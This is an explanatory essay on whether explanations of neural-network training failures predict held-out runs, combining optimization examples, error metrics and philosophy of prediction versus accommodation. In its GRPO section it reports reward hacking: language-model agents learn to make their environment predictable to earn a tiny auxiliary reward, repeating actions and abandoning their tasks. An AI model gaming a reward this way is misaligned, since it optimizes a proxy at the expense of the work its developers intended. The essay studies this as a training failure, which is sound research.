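# Testing whether an explanation of training failure is predictive: thresholds checked on held-out training runs

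## Training runs, random seeds and explanations of failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. Two training runs with the same network, data and settings can produce one usable network and one useless one. Researchers who see this usually compare the failed runs with the successful ones, find a difference between the two groups, and propose an explanation. The explanation is predictive if it also identifies the failures among runs that were not used to form it. Often it includes a threshold for some measured quantity, and runs that exceed the threshold are expected to fail while the others are not. Researchers can test the threshold by applying it to runs they did not use to find it.

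### What happens in a training run

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. They start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. The loss measures, as a single number, how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and training lowers it by repeating an operation called the gradient step. The computer takes a batch of data, calculates for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased (this slope is the gradient), and moves the weight in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, sets how far the weight moves. In the simplest version, the distance is η times the size of the gradient.

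A training run is one training of a network, from its starting weights until it reaches its planned number of steps or fails. Parts of a run are random, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. This randomness comes from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Everything else about a run is its configuration: the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and settings such as the learning rate.

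### How runs fail

The most obvious failure is divergence, in which the loss rises and does not come back down. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter language model whose training came close to diverging. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run recovered because a monitoring program restarts training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, whenever the loss spikes. About a thousand steps later, the program restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and training got past that point only after it was restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

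A study needs a rule for deciding whether a run counts as failed, called a failure label, because a loss spike that recovers may or may not count as a failure. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above the lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps.

A network can also collapse, giving the same output for every input. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) studies a case where the loss compares two sets of vectors, one for the inputs and one for their labels, and training adjusts both. If every input and every label ends up at the same vector, the two sets match perfectly and the loss is at its minimum. But the network's output no longer distinguishes one class from another, so accuracy falls to chance.

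Other runs settle at a poor result. The loss falls, flattens out and stays too high, and only a comparison with better runs or a required standard shows the failure. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, call this standard a performance bar and point out that the choice of bar depends on what the network is for. The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) concerns world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed while the loss on held-out data kept improving, so all five would have been labelled successful if that loss had been the measure.

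### When only the seed differs

The clearest small example comes from *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), an unreviewed, single-author preprint. Oskin trained eight language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early model that is very small by current standards. Each made one pass through the same web text in 272,687 steps, with the same learning rate schedule. The models differed only in initialization and data order.

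Oskin judged the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A perplexity of 19 means predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 19 candidates. Five models converged, at perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The best of the failures is about two points above the worst of the successes, while the successes span less than one point. The model at 21.6 is clearly outside the converged group, though "failed" is a debatable word for it because it still predicts text to some extent.

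*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a companion preprint, reports nine seeds of the same recipe, five of which gave usable models. The failures cover the same range of perplexity in both papers, so the two sets of runs very probably overlap and should not count as independent evidence. Oskin also looked inside the failed networks and found that they "share no single failure mode", so there may be more than one explanation for why they failed. In one network, the early layers had shrunk their internal signals to almost a single direction, whereas in another the middle layers spread theirs over far more directions than any healthy model did.

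The seed also determines outcomes in larger models and in other kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that differ only in the seed, all trained on text deliberately contaminated with 15% random tokens. Two diverged and two remained stable. With the same settings on clean text, none of their 20 seeds diverged at any model size they studied. In these experiments, the seed determined which runs failed, while the configuration determined how likely failure was.

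Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of the two things that a seed controls, initialization and data order. They fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT (trained it further on a new task) 2,100 times. On each of three small datasets, they tried every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders. Only the last layer's 2,048 weights, out of 340 million in the model, started at random values. Even so, some runs did no better than always giving the most frequent answer. Dodge and colleagues call these runs diverged, although they look more like collapse; the field uses both words loosely. Initialization and data order contributed about equally to the spread in results.

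Changing the random seed does not always change the outcome of training much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined fifty language-model runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and found them largely consistent. Two runs at the largest size were outliers, and they were the only ones with loss spikes. Oskin attributes his high failure rate to the lack of stabilizing techniques that a carefully tuned recipe would include. The same seed can also lead to different outcomes. In the world-model study, one seed led to collapse on one type of graphics card and a good result on another, with the same data and nominal settings. The comparison does not identify the reason.

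### An explanation worked through

A mechanistic explanation is an account of the process inside training that produces the failure. There is one case in which such an account can be given completely, in a few lines of algebra. Take a "network" with a single weight x and the loss

L(x) = λx²/2.

The graph of this loss is a bowl with its bottom at x = 0, and the number λ, its curvature, measures how sharply the sides rise. The gradient at x is λx, so a gradient step replaces x by

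x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Each step multiplies the weight x by the factor 1 − ηλ, so after t steps x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, the weight shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl. Because η and λ are both positive, the factor is always below 1, so the weight can diverge only if the factor falls below −1, which happens exactly when η exceeds 2/λ.

With λ = 10 the limit is 0.2. Let x start at 1, where the loss is 5. At η = 0.19 the factor is −0.9. The weight goes to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729, jumping from one side of the bowl to the other but always landing lower, and after 50 steps the loss is about 0.0001. At η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1. The weight goes to −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.331, and after 50 steps the loss is near 69,000. A change of 0.02 in one setting separates the two runs. (At exactly 0.2 the weight flips between 1 and −1 for ever,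 and the loss stays at 5.)

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the same derivation and extend it to bowls in many dimensions, where each principal direction has its own curvature and behaves like a separate one-weight problem. The steepest direction sets the limit on η. In their example the curvatures are 20 and 1, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09 both directions converge, and at η = 0.11 the steep one diverges while the shallow one still converges. A real network's loss is not such a bowl, and according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), real networks often cross the limit without becoming unstable.

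This explanation has a mechanism, a marker and a threshold. The mechanism is growing overshoot, in which each step carries the weight past the bottom and farther up the opposite side than it was before. The marker is the quantity measured in a run, here the curvature λ. The threshold is the value to compare it with, here 2/η. Together they give a threshold prediction: runs whose marker is beyond the threshold will fail, and the others will not.

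It is easy to have one of these without the others. The claim that runs fail because their steps overshoot is true of all the failed runs, but also of some healthy ones, and without a threshold it cannot separate the two. With λ = 10 and η = 0.15, for example, the factor is −0.5, so every step overshoots and the run still converges. Checking whether x is farther from the bottom after ten steps than it was at the start always separates failed runs from healthy ones on this loss, but it doesn't explain why the weight moved away, and it detects a failure only once it is under way.

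Research on real networks has to deal with markers of this second sort. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports on 4,084 runs of simple networks on synthetic tasks. In 1,106 of them, the internal signals had collapsed onto nearly a single direction, and fewer than 1% of those runs reached a low loss. The collapse looks like an excellent marker of failure, but in some runs an explosion may have caused it, because an exploding network also produces signals that a single direction dominates. In other runs, the collapse was present after a single gradient step. The preprint therefore presents collapse as a sign that a run is trapped, without claiming that training causes the collapse.

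For large language models, even the cause of loss spikes is disputed. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including runaway growth in the scores a network uses to weigh tokens against one another and the behavior of the Adam optimizer at large scale. It describes the nature of the spikes in large runs as an open problem.

### Counting the errors

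The threshold is always right on the one-weight loss, but it will sometimes be wrong on real networks, and there are standard ways of counting these errors. The ten runs below are invented. Each has a learning rate of 0.1, which gives a curvature threshold of 2/0.1 = 20, and a curvature measurement from early in training.

| Run | Curvature | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | fails | failed |
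| B | 27 | fails | failed |
| C | 24 | fails | healthy |
| D | 22 | fails | failed |
| E | 18 | healthy | healthy |
| F | 17 | healthy | failed |
| G | 15 | healthy | healthy |
| H | 12 | healthy | healthy |
| I | 11 | healthy | healthy |
| J | 8 | healthy | healthy |

The threshold marked run C, one of the six healthy runs, as a failure (a false alarm) and run F, one of the four failed runs, as healthy (a missed failure).

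Eight of the ten predictions are right, but someone who measured nothing and predicted that every run would be healthy would be right six times, because the base rate, the share of runs that fail, is four in ten. Among the fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two were outliers, so the same prediction would be right 96% of the time. A low base rate also makes a larger share of alarms false. If 4% of 300 runs failed and the threshold erred at the same rates as in the table, it would catch nine of the twelve failures and raise 48 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in six would be genuine, compared with three in four in the table.

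Base rates of failure vary enough to matter in practice. To train a detector of false answers, Choi and colleagues ran one fine-tuning recipe repeatedly with different seeds. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five scored below the passing threshold, and several of those were near chance.

The last measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one on the marker. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The table has four failed runs and six healthy ones, which makes 24 pairs. Runs A and B rank above all six healthy runs, D ranks above five and F above four. So 21 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

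AUC depends only on how the runs are ranked, so it cannot show whether the threshold is in the right place. If every curvature in the table were multiplied by ten and the threshold stayed at 20, the rule would predict that all ten runs fail, but the AUC would still be 0.875. A high AUC therefore supports curvature as a marker of failure, but the threshold of 20 needs a separate test.

All these measures are as easy to compute for an explanation devised after the runs as for one stated in advance. Oskin measured the angle between what a layer adds to the network's internal signal and the network's final answer in nine runs. Some of these angles exceeded 100 degrees in each of the four failed models, meaning that those layers pushed the signal away from the answer. None did in the five good models. A threshold of 100 degrees would therefore have given no false alarms and missed no failures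 on those nine runs. But Oskin found the pattern in finished networks, when he already knew which had failed, and he offers it as a description of them. How can one tell whether an explanation like this would have identified the failed runs beforehand?

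## Why fitting an explanation afterwards is weaker than predicting

Oskin's nine runs cannot settle the question, because the 100-degree rule came from those same runs. If some other measurement had separated the failed networks from the good ones, Oskin could have reported that one instead. Philosophers of science call it accommodation when someone builds or adjusts an explanation to fit results already known. There is a short argument that accommodation gives an explanation less support than prediction does.

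1. Evidence supports a hypothesis only so far as it would probably have come out otherwise if the hypothesis were false.
2. A researcher who adjusts an explanation until it fits the known runs would have found a fitting explanation for many other outcomes too.
3. So the fit was likely even if the explanation is false, and it gives the explanation little support.

If enough quantities are measured, one that has nothing to do with failure can separate failed runs from good ones by chance. Suppose four of nine runs failed. An irrelevant quantity is equally likely to give its four highest values to any of the 126 possible sets of four runs, so it ranks the four failed runs on top with probability 1/126. That result would be striking if only one quantity had been measured, but a trained network has hundreds of measurable quantities. With a hundred independent, irrelevant ones, the chance that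 at least one ranks every failed run above every good run is 55%. That quantity would have an AUC of 1 on these runs without explaining why they failed. On nine new runs with four failures, its chance of ranking the failed runs on top would again be 1 in 126.

Oskin may have tried far fewer measurements than that. A reader cannot recover the number from the separation itself.

The second premise is easy to overstate, though. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that facts used in building a hypothesis provide no evidence for it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also gives Colin Howson's reply that a hypothesis has a fixed content, so any given fact either refutes it or doesn't. A healthy network with an angle of 120 degrees would have refuted Oskin's rule, whatever Oskin knew when he found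 it, although his search for some rule or other could hardly have failed.

Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. This hypothesis comes from the data, which also support it very well, because there was good reason beforehand to expect the two shares to be close, and only one number was left to estimate. The same is true of the one-weight loss. If a single step at η = 0.19 takes x from 1 to −0.9, then 1 − 0.19λ must equal −0.9, so λ is 10 and the limit on the learning rate is 0.2. This limit is correct even though it was fitted to the data. Fitting weakens an explanation more when the researcher had more freedom in what to fit.

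### The objection that evidence has no date

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Their objection is serious. Suppose two researchers hold the same explanation with the same threshold, and the same forty runs agree with it, but one researcher wrote it down before the runs and the other afterwards. The explanation has the same consequences in both cases, so it is hard to see how the runs could support it more for one researcher than for the other.

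Keynes also argued that prediction looks better because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some prior reason for it, and that reason adds the support. A guess made without such a reason gets no extra support from being made before the data were seen.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, accepts that the relation between hypothesis and evidence does not depend on time, but denies that this settles whether timing matters. Let H be the hypothesis, E the evidence, and O the proposition that E was already known when someone proposed H. A reader who weighs H usually knows both E and whether O is true. Probability theory does not require P(H | E and not-O) to equal P(H | E and O).

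Maher illustrates the difference between fitting and predicting with a coin tossed 100 times. In one version, a subject watches 99 tosses, then reports those results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. In the other, a subject states all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 come out as stated. Both subjects assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it, but the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first version and near 1 in the second.

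A reader can infer more about the subject's method from correct predictions than from a report of known results. Suppose the reader starts by giving a one-in-a-million chance that the subject can predict tosses perfectly, and otherwise assumes the subject is guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰. After 99 correct predictions, the probability that the subject was guessing falls to around 10⁻²⁴. If the subject instead reads back 99 known results, the probability that the subject can predict tosses perfectly stays at one in a million.

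Prediction loses its advantage over fitting an explanation afterwards if the reader is already certain that the method used to find the explanation is reliable, or certain that it is random. For training failure, the method is to compare failed networks with healthy ones. This sometimes turns up a cause and sometimes a coincidence, and nobody knows how often it finds each, so we learn a lot about the method's reliability from a successful prediction.

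Maher also uses a historical case. Mendeleyev's 1871 periodic table held 62 elements, and he used its gaps to describe three undiscovered elements in detail. Chemists were sceptical of his approach, but after the first two were discovered, their confidence in the third rose sharply. Going from 62 known elements to 64 added too little evidence to explain this change, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions made the difference. The case is good evidence of what persuaded chemists. But Mill and Keynes dispute that the chemists were right to be persuaded, and the coin example is a better reply to them.

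### Results that the explanation was not built on

If timing matters only through the method, perhaps we should ask how a theory was built rather than when the evidence became known. Karl Popper counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the result when the theory was constructed. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theory was constructed to solve. His example was the odd behavior of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about well before Einstein. In Zahar's view, Einstein did not use it to construct relativity, so it could still test the theory. Michael Gardner later distinguished a simpler notion, use-novelty, which evidence has for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it.

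John Worrall developed this position and defended it again in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, where he denies that the order of theory and evidence matters. He argues that Maher's account fails to show any scientifically significant way in which the order matters, and that it amounts to a less well formulated version of his own.

Use-novelty is hard to check in practice because whether a theorist used a result depends partly on what they were thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether a theory deserves belief. Gardner worried that a theorist who knows a result may tailor the theory to it without noticing, so he preferred to ask what the theorist knew. This is sensible advice for training runs, because a researcher who has seen certain runs may sincerely but wrongly believe they didn't use them.

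Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2004), argues that a theory built to fit known data may be fudged. Someone who already knows the result can adjust the explanation, or the assumptions around it, until it gives that result, and readers cannot always detect the adjustment. Roger White, in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation* (2003), takes a view closer to Maher's. He argues that a correct prediction is a sign that the theorist was reliably aiming at the truth, whereas that reliability isn't needed to explain a fit the theorist designed.

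In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober attribute the weakness of accommodation, or fitting an explanation afterwards, to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a particular set of data along with whatever is general in it. In the earlier table of ten invented runs, a curvature threshold of 20 got runs C and F wrong. Adding two exceptions, that runs between 23 and 25 do not fail and runs between 16.5 and 17.5 do, gets all ten right. There is no reason to expect this rule to beat the plain threshold on new runs, because the exceptions describe two particular runs. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method used does not guard against overfitting. A researcher can guard against it by keeping the rule simple or by setting some runs aside while fitting it.

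Deborah Mayo's standard for tests is severity (*Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, 1996). A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the result and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. This turns something close to the first premise above into a requirement on tests. Searching a hundred irrelevant quantities for a perfect marker does badly by this standard, because the search would have found none only 45% of the time. The urn estimate does well, even though it was built from the data. Philosophers still debate the question, and *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that fitting an explanation afterwards has an advantage over predicting.

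### Old runs, vague predictions and HARKing

These accounts differ about why prediction matters, but nearly all allow old runs to test an explanation if the runs played no part in forming it. For Zahar and Worrall, such runs are as good as new ones. Maher nearly agrees, because O in his formal version means that the truth of E was an input to the method, regardless of dates. On Lipton's account, a researcher who never saw how a run turned out could not have adjusted the explanation to fit it. Hitchcock and Sober's worry about overfitting does not apply, because nobody fitted the explanation to these runs. For White, a match that nobody designed still needs explaining. Mayo would ask only whether a false explanation would probably have failed on those runs. Mill and Keynes would count the runs too, but would give no extra credit for having left them out. Only Popper would exclude them, because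 he requires the result to be unknown.

A vague prediction counts for little on almost any of these views, even if it is made early. For example, a prediction that at least 30 of 99 fair coin tosses will be heads will be right more than 99.9% of the time. It is novel by Popper's standard because it was made before the tosses, and by Gardner's because nobody used the results to construct it. But a guesser would have succeeded too, so the success is no evidence of a reliable method, and the test is not severe. Predicting that "some of these runs will become unstable" is weak for the same reason.

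Testing an explanation on results that were not used to build it (use-novelty) is not enough unless the test is also severe, meaning that the explanation would probably fail it if it were wrong. Neither condition strictly requires the explanation to be dated, but a date is easy proof that later results could not have shaped it.

That proof matters because people can misreport the order of events. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. In *State of the field*, Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus consider a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data she already had. Her lie seems to undercut her results, and they point out that this makes sense only if accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does. On Keynes's view, the lie would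 be about something irrelevant. Openly adjusting an explanation to known results is different, because readers can then discount the fit themselves.

### The variance criterion for GRPO

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives readers unusually good material for that kind of discounting, including an inventory of 74 training runs and a public ledger of predictions. It is an unreviewed preprint by a single independent researcher. The runs train language models as agents, mostly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model carries out tasks through text.

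The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each task several times, usually four here, and these attempts form a group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result, called the attempt's advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did.

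Wang added a small reward for correctly predicting what the environment would show next. The trouble starts when all four attempts fail at the task. Their task rewards are then identical, and only the small reward tells them apart. Suppose they earn 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average is 0.015 and the standard deviation about 0.011, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the rewards were ten times larger, the standard deviation would be ten times larger too and the advantages would not change. In symbols, if attempt i earns λsᵢ on top of a shared task reward (λ is here the size of the added reward), then

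(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where s̄ and σₛ are the average and standard deviation of s in the group, and λ cancels. (Wang's software pools the individual steps of the four attempts, which permits much larger advantages, and those measured reached 5 to 9.)

A negligible reward thus becomes the whole training signal, and the models learned to make the world predictable. One collapsed model predicted perfectly but solved no tasks. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model. Wang counts eleven runs that kept this reward and used the ordinary division by the standard deviation, and all eleven collapsed. The count excludes a synthetic environment in which even ordinary training barely succeeded.

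Wang generalizes this into a rule called the variance criterion. Under it, an added reward is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups during the phase when that variation dominates the advantage.

The criterion accounts for every collapse that arose through the reward. Wang rightly calls this retrodiction, and it is the weakest evidence in the preprint. The criterion was devised to explain the first collapses, and most of the later ones came from runs that used the same reward with a different model size, coefficient or grouping.

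Here are nine more entries from the ledger, reworded. The baseline, the same training without the added reward, succeeded at 44.1% of tasks in the final evaluation.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A reward for stated confidence is harmless, because confidence soon stops varying | No collapse; 38.6% in the final evaluation |
| A reward for accurate recall is harmless | Variation persisted; 44.3% |
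| A reward for progress in prediction is safe | Variation persisted; 32.1% |
| A random reward with matched variation causes collapse | No collapse; 23.4% late in training, when the baseline had 49.5% |
| Changing the prediction reward's size tenfold makes no difference | Collapse at all three sizes |
| Without the division by the standard deviation, there is no collapse | No collapse; 52.9% |
| Dropping groups in which every attempt fails prevents collapse | No collapse; 40.7% |
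| Weaker models collapse earlier, the largest last | Smallest at step 30, largest at 65, middle at 85 |
| Groups of 16 delay collapse further than groups of 8 | Step 80 for 16, step 135 for 8 |

The predictions about the division itself did well. The one about the size of the reward is the most impressive, because common sense suggests that a reward ten times smaller would do less harm. If the explanation were wrong, the error was most likely to show at the smallest coefficient. Wang notes that a small penalty for invalid actions goes through the same division, so the size test cannot separate its effect from that of the prediction reward. The baseline runs include the penalty and never collapse, which largely rules it out as the cause.

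The predictions about which rewards are safe, which test the variance criterion as a general rule, did much worse. At first Wang considered only the endpoint and counted a reward as safe if its variation would vanish once the model had mastered it. Wang expected the progress reward to pass this test, but the model's prediction accuracy levelled off at 0.92, the variation continued, and performance suffered. The prediction that the recall reward would do no harm was correct, but for the wrong reason. Wang expected recall to reach its ceiling quickly, but it climbed slowly from 0.65 to 0.95 and kept varying, and the final result was still level with the baseline.

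Wang then revised the criterion to follow the variation throughout training, and says that these two runs forced the change. The revised version correctly classes the progress reward as dangerous, but that run is one of the two Wang revised it to fit. The run is a failed prediction for the old version and was used to fit the new one, so the note in the ledger that the outcome is "consistent with trajectory form" should not raise anyone's confidence. The revised criterion now wrongly classes the recall reward as dangerous because its variation persisted, although it did no measurable harm in the final evaluation.

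The random reward varied as much as the prediction reward, but the model could not influence it. Wang had registered a prediction that it would cause collapse with no early improvement. The run showed no early improvement and performed poorly, but it never collapsed, and Wang scores the prediction as a half-hit. Wang then added a second condition to the criterion, hackability, which requires that the model be able to control the reward. Because Wang drew this reasonable condition from the run, the same run cannot also test it.

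Even with both conditions, the criterion does not predict collapse, because the recall and progress rewards satisfy both and neither run collapsed. Wang therefore calls the conditions necessary but not sufficient, and says it is still unknown what else separates the collapsing runs. A single collapse from a reward that did not vary, or that the model could not control, would still refute the claim that both conditions are necessary.

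Wang also excludes some collapses from the criterion's scope. When the largest model learned the prediction task through its loss instead of its reward, two of three seeds collapsed. This exclusion looks fair because this loss is never divided by the standard deviation, so the mechanism never covered those runs.

Wang committed each registered prediction before its run finished, which is a weaker guarantee than committing it before the run began.

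The alarm rule is separate evidence because its conditions don't include within-group variance. It raises an alarm once the model's outputs have become less varied (their entropy has declined), prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to fourteen other runs. It raised an alarm before all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised one false alarm among the eleven healthy runs. Picking four of the fourteen runs at random would include all three collapses with probability 1/91.

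This is a real held-out test, but a small one, and Wang reports most of its weaknesses. Two of the healthy runs had already helped to suggest the form of the rule, so only nine healthy runs are independent, and the 1/91 becomes 1/55. The healthy run that set off the alarm was the one with the confidence reward. It later scored below the baseline, so the test produced at most one false alarm. Another run is missing from the list without a good reason. The three runs that collapsed also share an environment, a model size and a type of reward with runs that Wang used to set the thresholds.

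The rule was never applied to five later collapses, two of which happened in a different environment, a simulated shop. These old runs played no part in setting the thresholds. Anyone with the logs could score them now, and the result would count as a test on nearly every view above.

### A marker with the same value in every run

Wang changed the criterion when predictions failed. In another single-author preprint, *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) kept the explanation and interpreted the failed predictions as consistent with it.

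Keskin trained spiking neural networks, whose units accumulate incoming pulses and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Each network had 2,000 interconnected units. Half of the networks also had 40 units that connected the input directly to the output, modelled loosely on Von Economo neurons, large cells in brain regions involved in social behavior. The task was to tell two kinds of pulse pattern apart, and a run failed if its accuracy never reached 0.80. Of the 50 runs with the direct path, 49 succeeded, compared with 35 of the 50 without it.

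The proposed explanation concerns gradients. Without the direct path, the training signal has to travel back through the interconnected units over 50 time steps, and each step multiplies it. Keskin proves that the factor per step is at most

α = 0.95 + ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the connection weights, the most that they can stretch any vector. When α is below 1, the signal must fade. This suggested a marker: networks with a lower initial spectral norm should fail more often.

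Keskin measured the spectral norm in 25 seeds and found values between 0.077 and 0.079 in all of them, including the two that failed without the direct path. The norm varied too little to identify the failed runs. A short calculation would have shown this before any training. In a large matrix of independent random entries, the spectral norm is close to twice the standard deviation of the entries times the square root of the matrix's width. For Keskin's settings this is 2 × 0.1 × √0.15, or about 0.077, whatever the seed.

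A second prediction was that networks without the direct path would have smaller gradients at the interconnecting weights. Over ten seeds, their gradients were instead 1.52 times larger on average. The one network of the ten that failed had gradients almost the same size as those in its twin with the direct path.

Keskin says that neither prediction came out as expected, so this is not HARKing. But Keskin then interprets both results as "consistent with the broader framework". Keskin takes the uniform spectral norm as a sign that every network starts near a critical point, with α at about 1.028, and treats this as strengthening the case. Keskin dismisses the larger gradients as uninformative because a high loss produced them. But lower norms or smaller gradients in the failed runs would also have supported the framework. By the first premise, an outcome is not evidence for the framework if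 the alternative would have supported it too.

The mathematics is also compatible with both a healthy run and a failed run. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.028 allows the signal to grow about fourfold, and because α is only an upper limit, the signal may also fade by any amount.

Keskin interprets another experiment just as generously. None of 13 new networks trained without the direct path failed, and the preprint calls this consistent with a 30% failure rate, even though it gives the probability of such a result as about 0.01. The original 15 failures were also unevenly distributed, with 2 among the first 25 seeds and 13 among the other 25. If every seed were equally likely to fail, a split that uneven would occur fewer than two times in a thousand. Something other than the seed may have differed between the two halves, which a theory of gradients would not explain.

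Keskin's revised suggestion is that the direct path makes gradients from different batches of data point in more consistent directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zahar distinguished revisions that have no new testable consequences from revisions that have some, but none that have been confirmed yet. Keskin's revision is the second, better kind, because it can be checked with a measurement that nobody has made on these networks. That measurement will test the explanation only if Keskin says beforehand how consistent a failed network's gradients would have to be for the explanation to be wrong.

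## Where the threshold comes from: derivation, extrapolation or fitting

The way a researcher arrives at a threshold mostly determines how much freedom they had to fit it to known runs. If they derive it from a model of training, the outcomes of earlier runs hardly affect its value. If they extrapolate it from a trend in smaller runs, they can still choose the trend. Fitting leaves the most freedom, because the researcher picks the value that best separates runs already known to have succeeded or failed. For example, the curvature limit of 2/η is derived, while the 100-degree cut for Oskin's networks is fitted.

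### Boundaries derived from a model of training

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on problems without giving it the correct answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training rewards the ones that agree with the majority. This strengthens the answer that was already most common, so the model tends to collapse onto a single answer for each problem. If that answer is wrong, the right one can disappear from the samples.

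Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, an unreviewed preprint, calculate how much exploration it takes to prevent this. Exploration here means anything in the training that keeps the probabilities spread over many answers. Their simplest model has one problem with n possible answers, where answer i has probability pᵢ. The reward for answer i is pᵢ itself, the chance that another sample would agree with it. Exploration pulls every probability towards 1/n with strength c. The network computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, and the score of answer i changes at the rate

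pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the average reward. The first term raises the scores of answers that earn more than the average, and the second raises the scores of answers whose probability is below 1/n.

Suppose first that the probabilities are almost equal and answer i has a tiny excess d, so that pᵢ = 1/n + d. S then differs from 1/n only by negligible terms of order d², and the rate becomes d/n − cd = (1/n − c)d. The excess grows and the even spread breaks up if c is below 1/n, but the excess shrinks if c is above 1/n.

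Now suppose that one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. This state can last only if the rate is zero, which after some algebra requires

c = (n/(n − 1)) · M(1 − M).

M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, so no such state exists when c exceeds n/(4(n − 1)). Hwang and Hwang prove that, above this threshold, every starting point leads to an even spread.

With n = 10, the boundaries are 0.1 and 10/36, or about 0.278. At c = 0.05, almost every start ends with one answer holding about 95% of the probability. At c = 0.3, each answer ends with 10%. At c = 0.2, an even spread and a state in which the leader has 76% are both stable, and the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the other nine answers start equal, a leader that starts above about 24% ends at 76%, and one that starts below that falls to 10%.

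The boundaries depend only on n and were set without using any run's outcome. But c is a setting, so the boundaries give the same prediction for every seed of a configuration. Two runs with the same c can have different predictions only when c lies between the boundaries.

### How well the boundaries held

Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. Each step sampled 16 letters for each of 32 questions. Estimating the reward from 16 samples reduces it to 14/16 of its strength, which lowers the two boundaries to 0.0875 and 0.243. Some runs started from a model with nearly even probabilities, and others from a collapsed one.

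The preprint reports that none of 132 runs with new seeds violated a boundary, but only 12 of those runs tested the two boundaries derived above. The other 120 used three set-ups, each with its own calculated boundaries. In 84 runs, a small network chose among 256 ordered actions. Another 28 used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and 8 used the majority reward.

Six of those 12 runs started in the state they were predicted to end in. The other six were predicted to change state, and all of them did. Two collapsed at c = 0.06, and four recovered from collapse at 0.26 or 0.30. The replication included another 285 runs, but most of them lay between two boundaries, where no outcome counts as a violation.

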